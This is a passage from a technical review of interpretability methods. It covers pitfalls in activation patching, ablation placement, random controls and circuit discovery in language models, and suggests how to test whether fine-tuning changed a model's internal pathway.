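T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀) − Y(a₀, v) + Y(a₀, b₀).

If B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed, T is 0. Setting both components to 3 in the example gives 6 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 0 for y₁ and 6 − 0 − 4 + 2 = 4 for y₂. The test also detects redundancy. For the two heads that can each do the job alone, using ablation as the change gives T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

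Kadu and colleagues ran the test on S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. T was typically 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest single value in a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' values were too close to numerical noise.

This is reassuring about how the two heads' outputs combine. But the test fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main effect of S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name mover attends.

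*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary patching effect combines a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In the indirect-object circuit, patching made some heads whose importance depends on other heads look unimportant, and made others look more important than they were. The interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. Replacements closer to the original should therefore reduce the problem, though they also test a smaller change.

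### States the network never reaches by itself

Patching can create an activation that no input would produce. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that three common methods produce activations measurably different from natural ones: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and exchanging learned subspaces.

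A patch can mislead by producing the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An unnatural activation is often harmless in itself. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same.

Grant and colleagues construct a small example with three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. They add the average difference between the classes to class B activations to see whether this turns them into class A.

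| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so the mechanism inferred from its success is wrong. Average activations can also differ from those that natural inputs produce. In this network, the mean of the two class A activations has a score of 0, so replacing either one with the mean would remove the classification.

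Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, another input normally has to exceed 1 to make the network choose a third class, but after the first patch 0.75 is enough. A test set in which that input never falls between 0.75 and 1 would miss the change.

Their proposed remedy is an extra training objective for interventions that learn which subspace to exchange. It penalises

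½‖ĥ − h‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h),

where ĥ is the patched activation and h is the average of natural activations with the properties the patch should create. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of this objective alone cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy remained above 99%, and the learned subspaces transferred better to new classes.

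The penalty also removes harmless differences. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The penalty can't help with ordinary ablation, which involves no training. A researcher can still report how far the patched activations are from natural ones, check whether the patch activates normally inactive units, and test the patch in varied contexts.

Cross-model patching is probably more likely than patching within one model to introduce activations that the receiving model would not produce itself. For example, an activation that is normal in a fine-tuned model may fall outside the base model's range. If patching it in changes the base model's answer, the researcher should check that it lies within that range before concluding that the two models use the same pathway.

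### Ablating the wrong numbers

An intervention can also mislead simply because it is applied in the wrong place. In each layer, GPT-2 small places the outputs of its 12 attention heads side by side, 64 numbers each, then multiplies all 768 numbers by an output matrix. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication removes that head's contribution. After it, each number can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them removes part of the heads' combined output instead.

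In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this mistake in existing code and compared the two versions on a simple copying task. Their effects for the 144 heads correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A short test prevents the error by running the ablation and checking that exactly one head's numbers have changed at the input to the projection.

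An intervention can also mislead when its effect is measured by accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make the right answer much less probable without changing accuracy. The model got none of the arithmetic examples right, so its accuracy there couldn't fall. Huang therefore used the log probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

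### Controls that vary too

Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the rest. Ablating one of them lowered the log probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five.

This test is less demanding than it appears, because the ranking of all heads correlated at 0.974 between the two halves of the data, and the top five in such a stable ranking will nearly always beat a random five. The effects are repeatable and unusually large, but four of the five heads are in the first two layers and may matter for almost any text. Huang tested this possibility by subtracting each head's effect on arithmetic. The selected heads then had only a weak advantage over random ones (p = 0.078), which weakened further with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

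Random controls can also vary so much that a single one is useless. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They built 12 sets, each containing the 100 heads that attended most to the relevant part of an image. Across the sets, they varied the images, the type of question and the token positions at which they measured attention. They compared each set with random sets that matched its number of heads in every layer.

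Blocking the heads' attention to the image tested whether the model needed them. For two of the 12 sets of heads, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more with a relevant image than with an irrelevant one. The difference averaged about zero for 250 random sets, 17 to 19 standard deviations below those two results. It was −0.002 for the 100 heads that attended most to images in general, so attention alone was a poor predictor of whether the model needed a head.

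They also forced the heads to attend to one picture in a grid. The score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the right picture, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads scored significantly higher than its random controls. One of the two sets that had passed the first test scored 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have found the chosen heads much better or much worse than random ones.

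The steering result may depend on how strong the steering is. Kadir and Sonntag forced nearly all of the heads' image attention onto one picture, but a small trial with weaker steering suggested that some selected sets did better than random ones. This is another reason to test several steering strengths.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that random controls also vary more in some models than in others. The standard deviation across its random ablations was 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B and 3.49 in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model in which ablating a community lowered the loss. In Pythia 1B, the result depended mostly on which random heads were chosen. The paper recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. Five sets can show that the controls vary, but the smallest possible p-value with five is about 0.17.

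### Finding the same circuit twice

Repeated searches for a circuit can return different connections, even in the same model and on the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They searched each model using five sets of words (common, rare, two in between and a mixture) and ran each search three times with new examples. Their method removes a connection if patching it changes the predictions by less than a set threshold.

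The circuits for different groups of words differed, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly for the same group. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between two circuits (the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.385 within a group and 0.366 between groups. Only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three repeats. Yet a circuit from one repeat had 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy on the examples used for another.

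Makou and colleagues conclude that many different circuits can express the same mechanism. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the examples determine which ones the search keeps. In the four larger models, connections found for at least three of the five kinds of text recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

The researchers also checked that their procedure could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised word after another, and used ablations to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

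But the circuits in the copying task aren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from the two rarer groups of words were 92.1% accurate on the two more common groups, while circuits from the more common groups were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of connections in the circuits for rarer words.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. They studied six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and indirect object identification, in five models. For each example, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks by estimated effect, then kept those selected for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons.

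| Median or average with EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. One reason is that tasks need many of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied greatly between examples.

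The two studies are compatible because they examine different units. Circuits for unrelated tasks look alike when compared by whole components, which are coarse units, but there are so many connections that even two circuits for the same task can differ in which ones they include. Tests that keep whole components can hide this second problem. In Pythia-1.4B, Makou and colleagues kept the connections common to all five kinds of text, and accuracy was about 12%. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, it rose to about 97%. The earlier test of Llama-7B's circuit in its fine-tuned versions kept whole heads, so it has the same weakness.

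The circuit found can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another way of estimating effects and found that the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and varied the examples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied more of the analysis, including the type of ablation, the measure and the prompts. The resulting circuits also differed in function, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement), which limits the conclusion that different circuits express one mechanism. However, the paper covers only one model and one task, and its circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same size.

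More stable methods exist. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents CEAP, whose circuits vary less than EAP-IG's when the data are resampled. The paper also recommends searching separately for each sentence template, because different templates can activate different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from repeated searches, although in image classification. Comparing circuits requires stability, but a stable method can still be wrong, since it could return the same incomplete circuit every time.

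### Testing whether a pathway changed

Given these results, before claiming that a pathway differs between two models, researchers would at least need to show that the same method reproduces the circuit within one model. Makou and colleagues found an overlap of 0.385 between circuits from the same model, Pythia-1.4B. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size each lack about 44% of the other's connections. A difference this large between the circuits of a fine-tuned model and its base model would therefore not be evidence of rerouting.

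A researcher should repeat the search in both models with fresh examples, keeping the method, threshold and type of ablation the same. A connection is a reasonable candidate for a real difference between the models if it appears in nearly every search of one and almost none of the other. If it appears in about half the searches of each, a single comparison can find it in only one model by chance, so that result isn't good evidence of a difference.

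The next step is to keep only the base circuit's connections in the fine-tuned model, and only the fine-tuned circuit's connections in the base model. If both circuits work in both models, the search may have found different connections from the same mechanism. If one fails, the researcher still needs to patch the candidate connection in both models, using the same range of patch strengths and accounting for backup components that could compensate for the patch. Otherwise, a backup that became stronger during fine-tuning could make an unchanged connection look less important.

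Researchers can test the whole procedure on models with a known difference. For example, they could train two versions of a small model to solve a task through different components, confirm the difference with direct ablations, and check that the procedure detects it. The procedure should also detect no difference between two sets of examples from the same model.
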